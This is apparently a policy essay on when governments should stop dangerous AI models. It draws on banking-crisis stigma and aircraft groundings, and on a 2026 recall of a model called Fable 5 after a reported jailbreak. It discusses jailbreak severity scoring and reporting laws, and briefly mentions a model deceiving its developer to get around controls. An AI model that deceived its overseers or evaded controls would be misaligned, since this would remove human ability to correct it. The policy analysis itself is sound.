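A vague policy is most dangerous when people have treated it as a promise. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank, and Bear Stearns's creditors escaped losses. Many lenders inferred that officials would also protect the creditors of Lehman Brothers, which was larger. Officials let Lehman go bankrupt on 15 September and agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG the next day. Lenders could no longer tell which firms officials would protect, so they cut back lending to many at once.

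Lehman's collapse also caused direct losses and drew attention to bad mortgage debts at other firms, so nobody can say how much of the panic came from the broken expectation of a rescue. But that expectation also adds to the direct losses, because creditors who feel sure of a rescue lend more and so have more to lose when it does not come.

### Published rules in finance

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue for public rules in *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability* (2024). They expect AI trading systems to make crises unfold too quickly for officials to deliberate, and they recommend standing facilities, which are support programmes that start automatically when markets meet a condition set in advance.

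Suppose a central bank announces that it will buy an asset whenever the price falls from £100 to £80. A trading system that believes the announcement has no reason to join a wave of selling in the hope of buying the asset back at £60. Danielsson and Uthemann compare this with short-term interest rates. Traders accept the rate a central bank announces because they know the bank can enforce it, so the bank may not need to trade at all.

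They also answer the charge of moral hazard this way. If the rule prevents the panic, banks never need the facility, and it does not shield them from their own mistakes. They concede that firms will exploit a badly designed facility. For instance, banks would collect poor assets if a central bank promised to pay a good price for them.

These arguments are about incentives and include no measurements of how such a facility has performed against AI traders. A related paper, *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, uses a game-theoretic model to argue that AI worsens existing weaknesses in the financial system, such as heavy borrowing and opacity.

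Only part of the case applies to dangerous AI models. Calming people's fears does not make a model safer, but developers, like banks, can plan around a published rule. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves doubt that a "kill switch" for AI in finance would be workable, because it might not be clear how the system would function with an important part turned off.

### Whether officials will act

Officials could be vague about whether they will intervene on an AI model, what evidence would make them intervene, or what would let the model return to use. The arguments from banking apply differently to each.

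Vagueness about whether officials will shut down a dangerous AI model is mostly harmful, because it lets developers hope to avoid a shutdown they fear. Banks, by contrast, want to be rescued, so vagueness makes them less sure of something they hope for. Officials who want developers to be careful should make it as clear as they can that they will stop a model that proves dangerous. They can be vaguer about whether they would compensate the developer afterwards, because a developer hoping for compensation is in the same position as a bank hoping for rescue.

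Chance is better used to decide which models to examine. In the previous section's example, testing cost a developer £2 million and saved it £3.2 million if officials were certain to stop a dangerous model. Suppose officials can stop a model only after a thorough examination shows that it is dangerous, and they examine two in every three models, picked at random. Testing then saves the developer about £2.1 million, still more than it costs, and officials do a third less work. They could announce those odds. They would also find it easier to stick to the draw than a central bank would, because examining one more model costs far less than letting a bank collapse.

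### Who has the power to stop an AI system

Ambiguity can be constructive only if officials have a power they might use. For most AI systems, lawmakers have not settled who has one.

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported cases, to study what happened when AI systems caused harm. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents according to instructions written beforehand. Perez set aside 187 in which AI was incidental. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm.

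Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 of the 241 cases that involved a stop. Government agencies acted in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. A cutoff built into the system worked in only 32. Stops were more common for systems that acted with little supervision (32 per cent) than for tools with no autonomy (18 per cent).

Perez classified 340 of the 972 cases as ones where somebody could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but no one had the means or the authority. Perez attributes 506 of these to a gap in law or institutions and 126 to a gap in technology. For example, American courts kept using COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, for years after critics documented its errors and racial bias, because no institution was responsible for suspending it.

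The figure for legal gaps is less reliable than the one for stops. The instructions counted harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. The two models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 per cent. Perez checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed, and five needed correcting. The pattern reversed among the most autonomous systems, where technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

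The 80 per cent also does not measure how likely a government is to tolerate a dangerous frontier model. The database consists mainly of deepfakes, defamation, biased decisions and similar harms. It leaves out unreported harms, and probably many that someone quietly prevented. If a company withdrew a product after the damage was complete, that did not count as stopping the harm.

Perez's survey of 40 governance instruments has fewer such problems, since anyone can check it against their texts. The seven instruments with binding requirements differ in who can act and what has to happen before they can.

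| Law | Who can or must stop what | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can have a general-purpose model withdrawn; organisations using a high-risk system must suspend their own use | For those organisations, reason to think the system poses a risk |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central agency can require an emergency shutdown, unless the recipient has good cause to refuse | Imminent harm to life or body |
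| Korea, Framework Act on AI | A minister can order a company to end a violation | An investigation that finds a breach |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | State agencies can require suspension or recall | A serious incident |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Regulators can suspend a service | A violation that is serious or that the provider refuses to correct |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | The provider must limit or stop its service; regulators can also order a stop | For the provider, discovery of a major security threat |
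| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider must revoke a customer's licence | The customer has disabled labels identifying AI-made content |

Several of these laws name a condition but leave the regulated company to decide whether it has arisen. Under the EU AI Act, an organisation that uses AI in a sensitive area such as hiring must judge whether the system has become risky, using the supplier's instructions. The Act also requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar that brings them to "a halt in a safe state". According to Perez, the Act does not define a safe state, and no public authority may use the button.

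The Commission's power over general-purpose models is stronger. A company that disobeys can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that sign an accompanying code of practice commit to withdrawing a model, if necessary, when its risks are unacceptable, but each company makes that judgement about its own model.

The United States has no such power written specifically for AI. According to Perez, Executive Order 14409, the June order on voluntary testing, assigns security tasks to five officials but puts none of them in charge. The Commerce Secretary, who signed the recall order, is not one of the five.

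A bill introduced in the House in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would fill part of the gap. Large developers would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off particular users or uses, and shut it down altogether. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate measures after an incident of a kind the bill defines. The developer would have to obey at once, but it could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, receive a decision within five days, and then go to a federal appeals court. Congress had not passed the bill by October.

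Under this bill, developers would know who could stop them and how to appeal. But Perez notes that the Secretary could act only after an incident, even if officials saw serious harm coming. A jailbreak that had not yet hurt anyone, like the one Amazon reported, might not qualify. Officials who wanted to act on such evidence would still have to improvise.

### A published scale for jailbreaks

Officials cannot publish everything about a trigger. A full description of a jailbreak would help attackers, and intelligence agencies protect their sources. Officials can still publish the standard that the evidence has to meet and show the evidence itself to the developer in private, since a developer that receives an order without reasons does not know what to repair.

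After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft standard for one kind of evidence, jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. It scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
- breadth, or how many different targets and tasks the same technique works on;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into an attack;
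- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The scores add up to one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level, for instance if a fix is unlikely soon, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores.

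Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a level above CJS-0 because attackers would have gained something new. Today the same jailbreak would be CJS-0, even though the model would do the same thing, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

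The choice of baseline favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute. If, as Anthropic says, weaker public models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report, the jailbreak might have scored zero. Officials seem to have worried about what a model as capable as Fable 5 could do once anyone got past its safeguards, and that worry counts for little on the scale unless an assessor chooses to raise the level. The baseline also rises as rival companies release stronger models, so the same jailbreak adds less to what attackers already have and scores lower, even if attackers in general have become more dangerous.

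The draft sets out levels of jailbreak severity but doesn't say what anyone should do at each level. To use it as a trigger for intervention, a government would have to assign responses to the levels and decide who does the scoring. If developers scored their own models, the scale would have the same weakness as the European rules.

Developers might also do just enough to stay below the shutdown threshold. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, so a developer could lower the jailbreak's score by securing the researcher's silence without fixing the flaw. Secrecy reduces the immediate danger, but only until someone else finds the same technique. The American banks approved for aid in 2008 similarly improved their capital ratios while moving into riskier assets.

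Suppose officials announce that they will stop any model whose flaws carry more than £50 million of expected harm. A developer's model carries £60 million. A £1 million patch would reduce that to £49 million, and a £5 million overhaul would reduce it to £10 million. A stop would cost the developer £40 million, while other people would bear all the harm. Either repair avoids the stop, so the developer chooses the cheaper patch. The total cost to society, counting the repair and the expected harm, is then £50 million, compared with £15 million for the overhaul.

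A secret threshold would change the developer's choice. If the developer thought the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and £100 million, it would expect a 49 per cent chance of being stopped with the patch and a 10 per cent chance with the overhaul. Officials could get the same result openly by charging the developer 40 pence for every pound of expected harm that remained.

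| Rule | Developer's expected cost with the patch | With the overhaul | Which does it choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published threshold of £50m | £1m | £5m | Patch |
| Secret threshold | £20.6m | £9m | Overhaul |
| Published charge that rises with the harm | £20.6m | £9m | Overhaul |

Even this argument, the best one for a vague trigger, is weaker than the argument for a graduated one. Officials with a secret threshold might stop a fairly safe model or leave a dangerous one running, and they could move the threshold to suit themselves. With a graduated trigger of five levels, a government could require a report at one level, restrict some uses at the next, and order a withdrawal only at the top. Developers would still have some reason to stop just short of each level, but they would gain less by doing so.

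Officials have good reason to keep the specific tests secret, because a developer that knew the exact prompts in advance could train its model to refuse those and little else. Schools deal with the same problem by publishing the syllabus and withholding the exam questions.

### How a stopped model returns

Aviation regulators publish the conditions a grounded aircraft must meet before it can fly again, but set no date for its return. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, days after its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. In November 2020 it lifted the ban and listed the work each aircraft needed "before further flight". After two battery incidents in January 2013, it grounded the Boeing 787 until operators modified the battery system by an approved method. The airlines had to show that they had dealt with the danger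 but, as Perez points out, neither aircraft's return depended on finishing the accident investigation.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months, whatever the condition of each rig. A federal judge blocked this "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" because officials had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department replaced the ban with a similar one. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permits fell by about 71 per cent, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, although the spill itself probably accounts for some of this.

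Leaving the end date of a stop open but publishing the conditions for ending it suits AI for the same reason that it suits aircraft. The developer can shorten the stop by repairing the model, and customers can judge the developer's progress. The uncertain timing also has the effect that Nosal and Ordonez described in banks, because a developer that expects a costly delay has a reason to avoid being the one whose model officials stop. If the conditions are also secret, lobbying may get the model back sooner than repairing it would.

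Officials will sometimes be unable to specify a repair that would make a model safe, as an engineer can for a battery case, because a classifier that blocks one jailbreak may miss the next. Officials can at least publish the procedure, including who will test the repaired model and who will judge the results. Perez proposes that every emergency order state its reasons, the conditions for resuming and who can certify that the developer has met them. It should also expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary.

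The terms of a stop also need to cover the system while it is halted. In July 2013, a crew parked an oil train overnight above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut down its engine, following railway instructions. Without the engine, the air brakes slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Canadian regulators responded with rules on how to secure a parked train.

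AI agents, which carry out tasks through other software, present a similar problem. If a developer switches off the model, the program that was using it may keep running on another company's servers and carry out instructions it has already received. Switching off the model also doesn't reverse payments or recall messages that have already gone out. Before anyone restarts such a system, they need records showing which parts stopped and what the rest did in the meantime. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve the model and its operating data after an order, but Perez notes that the Act sets no sequence for the measures it lists.

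## How fear of a stop discourages disclosure

Officials often learn about a flaw in an AI model from the people who found it. If a report could lead officials to take the model off the market, anyone who earns money from the model has a reason to keep quiet. Banks have a similar problem with emergency loans. Depositors who hear that a bank has taken one may decide the bank is weak and withdraw their money, so a bank that is short of cash may put off borrowing or pay more to borrow elsewhere.

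### What banks paid to avoid the Federal Reserve

The US Federal Reserve makes emergency loans to banks through its discount window. Until 2003 it charged low rates but lent only to banks that had run out of private lenders, so borrowing was a clear sign of trouble. It then began charging sound banks a higher rate and stopped asking why they needed the money. When credit became scarce in 2007, banks still avoided the discount window, even after the Fed halved the extra charge and announced that it would see borrowing as a sign of strength.

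In December 2007 the Fed also began to hold loan auctions designed to avoid stigma. Banks bid every two weeks and waited three days for the money, which suggested that they were not desperate. Each bank could take at most a tenth of the total, so a fully subscribed auction had at least ten winners and no single bank stood out.

*Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2011) used these auctions to measure stigma. The same banks could use both facilities with the same collateral, and the window's terms were at least as good. Every winner paid the lowest accepted bid. A bank that didn't fear the window should never have bid above the window's rate, because if it bid less and lost, it could still borrow from the window on the day the auction money arrived. Only a bank willing to pay extra to avoid the window had a reason to bid more.

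Between December 2007 and September 2008, 185 banks took part in 21 auctions, and they bid above the window's rate 56 per cent of the time. Half of the banks that ever bid above that rate did so in at least two-thirds of the auctions they entered, so occasional mistakes are an unlikely explanation. These bids exceeded the window's rate by 0.44 percentage points on average, and by 1.43 points just after Lehman Brothers failed. The true premium may have been higher, since banks may have been willing to pay more than they bid.

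On a 28-day loan of $100 million, 0.44 percentage points comes to only about $34,000, so avoiding the discount window was cheap for a bank that could borrow elsewhere. A bank without an alternative might have had to sell assets at a loss or wait until it was in worse trouble.

The stigma has lasted. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar (2024), in *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis*, examined overnight loans between banks from 2014 to 2024. In 2020 the eight largest US banks announced that they had borrowed from the discount window, partly to encourage others. But from mid-2022, eight months before the banking turmoil of March 2023, many banks were again paying more than the window's rate to borrow elsewhere, and they still were a year after the turmoil. Banks that used the window were less likely to fail than a typical bank, so depositors who treated borrowing from it as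 a sign of weakness were mistaken. Banks that paid extra to borrow elsewhere were more than three times as likely to fail, though paying extra did not necessarily cause the failures, because weak banks have more to hide.

### When the borrowers' names came out

The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a US government agency, began lending confidentially to struggling banks in February 1932. In July, Congress required monthly lists of new borrowers, which its clerks were supposed to keep secret until Congress met again in December. *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities* (Anbil and Vossmeyer 2017) describes how, on 22 August, the clerk of the House of Representatives nevertheless published the first list, which covered loans approved in the last 11 days of July. The date of a bank's loan therefore determined whether the public learned its name, and the clerk could not single out the weakest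 banks.

Anbil (2018), in *Managing stigma during a financial crisis*, compared banks on the published lists with borrowers left off them and found that depositors withdrew more from the named banks. A 2015 version put the loss at 5 to 7 per cent of the deposit-to-asset ratio. In the 2017 version, Anbil also found that once later lists had named other banks, the stigma faded for those named first.

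Other banks became reluctant to apply. Vossmeyer (2016), in *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior*, counted requests to the RFC from banks in five states. First-time applications fell from an average of 3.45 a day before the names were published to 0.60 a day afterwards. Total requests fell much less, from 4.71 to 4.03 a day, because existing borrowers kept asking for more. Some of the fall in new applicants might have happened anyway, since the neediest banks had probably applied in the first six months. But using a statistical model, Vossmeyer found that the drop came when newspapers published the names in August, with little change when the disclosure law passed in July. Vossmeyer also notes that an earlier study by Mason found positive effects from publication.

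Some banks could instead borrow from the Federal Reserve, which kept borrowers' names secret. According to Anbil and Vossmeyer (2019), in *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities*, only weaker banks with fewer liquid assets used the RFC after the leak, while stronger ones went to the Federal Reserve. This would have made borrowing from the RFC an even worse sign of a bank's health.

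A forced closure can damage a bank's reputation long after it reopens. The US government closed every bank in March 1933 and let them reopen in stages. Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2023), in *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions*, found that for a decade deposits grew faster at banks that reopened quickly than at equally strong or stronger banks that reopened a few days or weeks later. If customers treat a withdrawn AI model the same way, a developer that reports a flaw risks losing much more than a few weeks of sales.

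### When expecting a halt brings it closer

Fear of a stop can also make people act sooner. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that halted share trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 per cent. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in a draft of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, recount that the index reached both limits on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. When trading resumed after the 15-minute halt, the index reached the second limit in only seven minutes. On 7 January it reached both limits again, and the whole trading session lasted half an hour. Regulators suspended the rule that day.

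The paper explains how a circuit breaker could contribute to such a fall. In its model, some investors are more optimistic than others and borrow money to buy extra shares. This is safe only while they can sell quickly if bad news arrives. They can't sell during a halt, so they have to reduce their borrowing before it begins. The pessimists then have to buy the shares, and the price falls to what the pessimists think they are worth. Optimists who see a halt coming start selling early, which pushes the price towards the limit, a pattern traders call the magnet effect. Regulators who choose a limit based on years without a circuit breaker will therefore underestimate how often prices will reach it.

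The published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), tests the model on US data. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the researchers examined futures on the S&P 500 share index from 2013 to 2020. As the market fell towards a limit, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, further falls became more likely, and trading increased. These results fit the model, but bad news can have the same effects without a circuit breaker. The Chinese case is also ambiguous, because the market had been unstable since the previous year. Another study, *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to calm the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

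A developer can switch off a hosted AI model without warning, which leaves little time for anyone to react. But suppose officials announced that they would withdraw any model after three reports of serious jailbreaks. After the second report, an attacker with a working jailbreak would have a reason to use it before the model was withdrawn, which would bring harm forward, much as traders may rush to trade before a stock market halt. The developer would also have more reason to hide a third jailbreak from officials, which would delay the withdrawal and leave users exposed for longer. Nobody has measured either effect in AI.

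Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, advises regulators to watch for direct signs that a market has stopped working, as well as watching prices. For AI, this would mean judging a flaw by what it lets people do, because a rule based on the number of reports would punish the developers that searched hardest for flaws.

### Deciding whether to report a flaw

Suppose a developer finds a serious flaw in a model that is already on sale. The developer can tell officials or repair the flaw quietly. It thinks a report would have a 50 per cent chance of leading to a stop, which would cost it £40 million, so the expected loss is £20 million. If it says nothing, there is a 20 per cent chance that officials will find out anyway and stop the model, an expected loss of £8 million, so it chooses the quiet repair. Other developers whose models share the flaw receive no warning, and nobody outside the company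 checks the repair.

| Change in the rules | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Does the developer report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £20m | £8m | No |
| £1m fine for hiding a flaw | £20m | £8.2m | No |
| £70m fine for hiding a flaw | £20m | £22m | Yes |
| Hidden flaws come out 60% of the time | £20m | £24m | Yes |
| Prompt reports lead to a stop only 15% of the time | £6m | £8m | Yes |

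The fine has to exceed £60 million to work because the developer expects to pay it only one time in five. Officials could instead make hidden flaws more likely to be discovered, or be more lenient with developers that report promptly. Leniency depends on developers trusting officials to keep their promises, and officials who receive an alarming report may want to stop the model anyway. Leniency could also encourage careless releases unless the developer still had to pay for any harm the flaw caused.

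Outside researchers have less to lose from a stop than the developer does, but a partner that has invested in the developer or sells its model may lose a great deal, and a competitor may gain customers. If reports easily lead to stops, partners may report too little to officials and competitors too much.

### After the Amazon report

Amazon told officials about the Fable 5 jailbreak despite its large investment in Anthropic, so a financial stake doesn't always keep a partner quiet. But no government had ordered such a recall before, so Amazon had little reason to expect one. The next partner to find a flaw will know that all of a model's users can lose access within about a day of a conversation with officials.

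The order also worried professional security researchers. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), published four days later, discussed whether the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research. Security teams often use exploit demonstrations like the one in Amazon's report to understand and repair flaws. The administration was also calling a security researcher caught up in the dispute a "radical Democrat", so other researchers could reasonably worry about becoming political targets.

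Other developments may have encouraged reporting. Anthropic worked on its severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so the order had not ended its cooperation with Amazon. Anthropic also invited outsiders to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service that handles reports of security flaws, and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. However, it promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, so a researcher who reports one may set off another intervention.

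None of this shows whether disclosure rose or fell. Anthropic's announcements of the HackerOne programme give no figures for earlier reports, and there appears to be no public count of reports in the months before and after the order. Even a rise in submissions would be hard to interpret, because a new channel can attract reports that researchers would previously have sent elsewhere.

### Deadlines, confidentiality and rewards

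Legal deadlines limit how long a developer can wait to report an incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A fine of that size probably gives a developer little added reason to report when a stop would cost tens of millions.

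With a shorter reporting deadline, officials learn of a problem sooner, but the developer has less time to prepare a repair, which may be its best argument against a stop. A duty to report that begins when a developer discovers a problem also gives it some reason not to look for problems.

SB 53 also covers few flaws that have not yet hurt anyone. Its critical safety incidents are mainly cases of harm, such as deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. They also include a model deceiving its developer outside a test to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A jailbreak like Amazon's, found by researchers and with no known victims, would probably not qualify.

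Confidential reporting removes some of the stigma. After the 1933 bank closures, New York's regulators stopped publishing the balance sheets of state-chartered banks for two years, while the regulator of national banks kept publishing theirs. Anderson and Copeland (2019), in *Information Management in Times of Crisis*, found that the state banks lost significantly fewer deposits than the national banks in 1933. The difference disappeared in 1934, after the government began insuring deposits. Publicity can make a sound bank fail by frightening its depositors, but the users of a flawed AI model may need to know about the flaw to protect themselves. One compromise is to delay publication. Since 2010, US law has required the Fed to name discount window borrowers after a two-year delay.

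Keeping incident reports from the public does not help a developer that fears the government. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law but lets the state share them with federal agencies, which could order a stop. Armantier and colleagues point out that banks may have the same worry because the Fed both lends to them and regulates them.

The Fed's auctions suggest making reporting routine as another remedy. If every developer had to report all its serious jailbreaks each month, a single report would reveal little about the company that sent it. Officials would also be less likely to treat each report as an emergency.

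Bug bounties, payments to outsiders who report flaws, give more people a reason to search. Developers were already using them before the June order, according to the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). By January 2026, testers had made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours to break one of Anthropic's defences, and had found some narrower jailbreaks but no universal one. Unless the law requires disclosure, the developer still decides whether to tell officials about a flaw. Bounties make developers less likely to hide one, because the outsider who found it might reveal it.

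SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who assess serious risks and report a catastrophic danger, but it does not give outside researchers or business partners the same protection. Researchers may also fear prosecution because, according to an article in Lawfare, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar laws often fail to distinguish honest research from criminal hacking. The article quotes an anonymous researcher who emailed people about a security incident and then faced armed police. A legal exemption for good-faith research would remove that risk, but it would not reassure a partner that stood to lose money from a recall.

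### Whether stops encourage early testing

The opposite argument is that public stops make developers look harder for flaws. A developer that finds a flaw before release can repair it without losing sales. If it expects officials to stop dangerous models, testing can pay for itself, as in the earlier example where £2 million of testing saved a developer £3.2 million.

Developers could both test more before release and disclose less afterwards. Anthropic's new reporting channel is some evidence that the order encouraged looking for problems, although the company may also have wanted to satisfy officials.

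A fall in the number of reports could mean either that models have fewer flaws or that developers are hiding more of them. To tell which, researchers would need to know when each developer first recorded a serious flaw, when it told officials and when it finished the repair. If fear of a stop is discouraging disclosure, the time between recording a flaw and telling officials should have grown since June 2026, and outsiders should more often report flaws that the developer already knew about. If the fear is mainly encouraging early testing, developers should be finding a larger share of flaws before release, and outsiders should be finding fewer per hour of searching after release.

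The best comparison would be between the most capable models, which officials might stop, and weaker ones, which they left on the market in June. Regulators could also test disclosure directly by having an undercover researcher send each developer a real jailbreak that officials already knew about. They could then see which developers passed it on and how long each took.

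## What users and dependent businesses do after a model is withdrawn

Users who lose a model may change their opinion of the model, the company that makes it, or whoever has the power to remove it. A user who distrusts the model may switch to another from the same company, while one who distrusts the company will look for a rival. A business that lost Fable 5 in June 2026 could still think as highly of the model and Anthropic as before, but decide not to depend on software that the US government could switch off.

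Complaints after a withdrawal are a poor guide to what users will do, because complaining is easy and changing suppliers takes work.

### How software projects handled planned retirements

The best record of behaviour comes from routine retirements, which developers announce in advance. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub, where programmers store and share code, for projects moving away from old OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Kim found 22,555 commits (saved changes to code) in 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of the commits to an announced retirement, and 3,933 of those concerned models that had already shut down.

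Kim estimated from these 3,933 commits that programmers made 82 per cent of their moves away from retired models after the shutdown date. The raw figure was 72 per cent, which Kim adjusted because two people who read a sample of 300 matched commits judged that only 62 per cent were real moves. The median move came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the announcement.

A late move did not always mean a broken product. The two readers classed 40 per cent of the real late moves as repairs to software in use and 45 per cent as planned changes that mentioned no failure. But some failures went unnoticed for weeks because the software hid the error. For example, one program labelled every dog a golden retriever after it lost its model.

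Projects generally moved earlier when they had more notice, though with large exceptions.

| What the company retired | Days of notice | Moves made after shutdown (raw figures) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants | 365 | 14% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 91% |
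| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |

Kim estimated that multiplying the notice by about 2.7 cuts the odds of a late move by roughly three quarters. If 86 per cent of projects moved late after 60 days' notice, about 61 per cent would do so after 163 days. However, the estimate covers only 13 retirements and depends a good deal on the Assistants API. Leaving that service meant rewriting code, whereas leaving a model often meant only changing a name, so programmers may have planned ahead for reasons other than the length of the notice.

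Few projects left the company that had retired their model. In the 2,236 cases where the programmer named the replacement, 8 per cent moved to another company and 16 per cent added a second company while keeping the first. Programmers who reported a breakdown were no more likely to leave than those who did not.

Projects did not prepare better after going through one retirement, either. Kim found 85 projects that went through two or more, and they made 73 per cent of their moves late both the first time and afterwards. Their median delay after a shutdown did fall, from 45 days the first time to 22 days later on. With so few projects, the true share of late moves could have risen or fallen by up to 13 percentage points, so the result rules out only a large improvement.

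These were all planned retirements, so the projects learned little from them about emergencies. Most projects could also move to a successor that the same company recommended. Unlike a retirement, a sudden recall might frighten customers into preparing.

Still, customers who were not ready after 60 days' notice would probably not be ready with no notice. Only 9 per cent of the late moves came within a week of the shutdown, and 27 per cent within a month. At that pace, most projects that depended on a recalled model would still have had no replacement after the 18 days that Fable 5 was absent. Some of Kim's projects were probably hobbies or out of use, so businesses with paying customers may well move faster. But the sample also leaves out projects that never recovered.

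Kim's results also suggest that officials would not make a stop much less disruptive just by having customers keep a second supplier. About 3 per cent of the moves came from projects that already used software designed to switch between suppliers, and 70 per cent of these moves were also late. Being able to switch helped little unless someone was watching for the shutdown and had tested a replacement.

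### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy with almost no warning to users. The block lasted about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

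Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that Italians made more use of tools for bypassing internet blocks, judging by Google searches and traffic on Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Output may therefore have recovered because programmers regained access to ChatGPT, or because they found other ways to work.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later version with data on more than 36,000 users, reported more mixed results. During the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The fall by half is therefore a shaky estimate of the harm a ban does. The evidence that users circumvented the ban came from separate data and is easier to believe, because they only needed to appear to be in another country.

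Users could not have kept access by disguising themselves in June 2026, because Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everyone. Those who wanted an equally capable model had to go to another developer. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality and had kept the model running for Americans, as the order allowed, foreign users would have had the same reason as the Italians to disguise themselves.

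### Calls for independence after June 2026

European politicians responded to the recall by demanding AI that no foreign government could withdraw. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collected their reactions. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controlled such infrastructure could unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5.

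The model had been available to the public for only three days, so few hospitals can have come to depend on it. The politicians worried mainly about the next withdrawal, and they complained more about Washington than about Anthropic or its model. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europeans had always known they were dependent but had "never really felt" it.

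Much of the policy that followed these speeches was already under way. The European Commission had published a package of measures on technological independence on 3 June, nine days before the recall, and the UK had announced a £500 million Sovereign AI Unit in April. The Commission's proposal would require only about a tenth of cloud contracts to meet a strong standard of European control.

Governments were meanwhile trying to regain access to the American models. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) reported that the UK and the EU were seeking exemptions from the order, and that EU and US officials had discussed a scheme for trusted partners. An exemption would have restored access, but Washington could have revoked it just as easily. Companies also kept signing deals with American suppliers. For example, the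 British AI company Ineffable Intelligence had just agreed to develop its models on Google's cloud service.

Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* found the same priorities among larger businesses. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, said that most cared more about adopting AI and how well it performed than about independence, though he thought companies with valuable trade secrets took independence more seriously. The software company SAP, which has its own products to sell, wrote in June that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable".

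Some companies spread the risk by using models from several suppliers. Siemens uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen alongside American and European ones, and Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek, among others. Large companies often buy from several suppliers anyway, so these examples are not evidence that the recall changed what they did.

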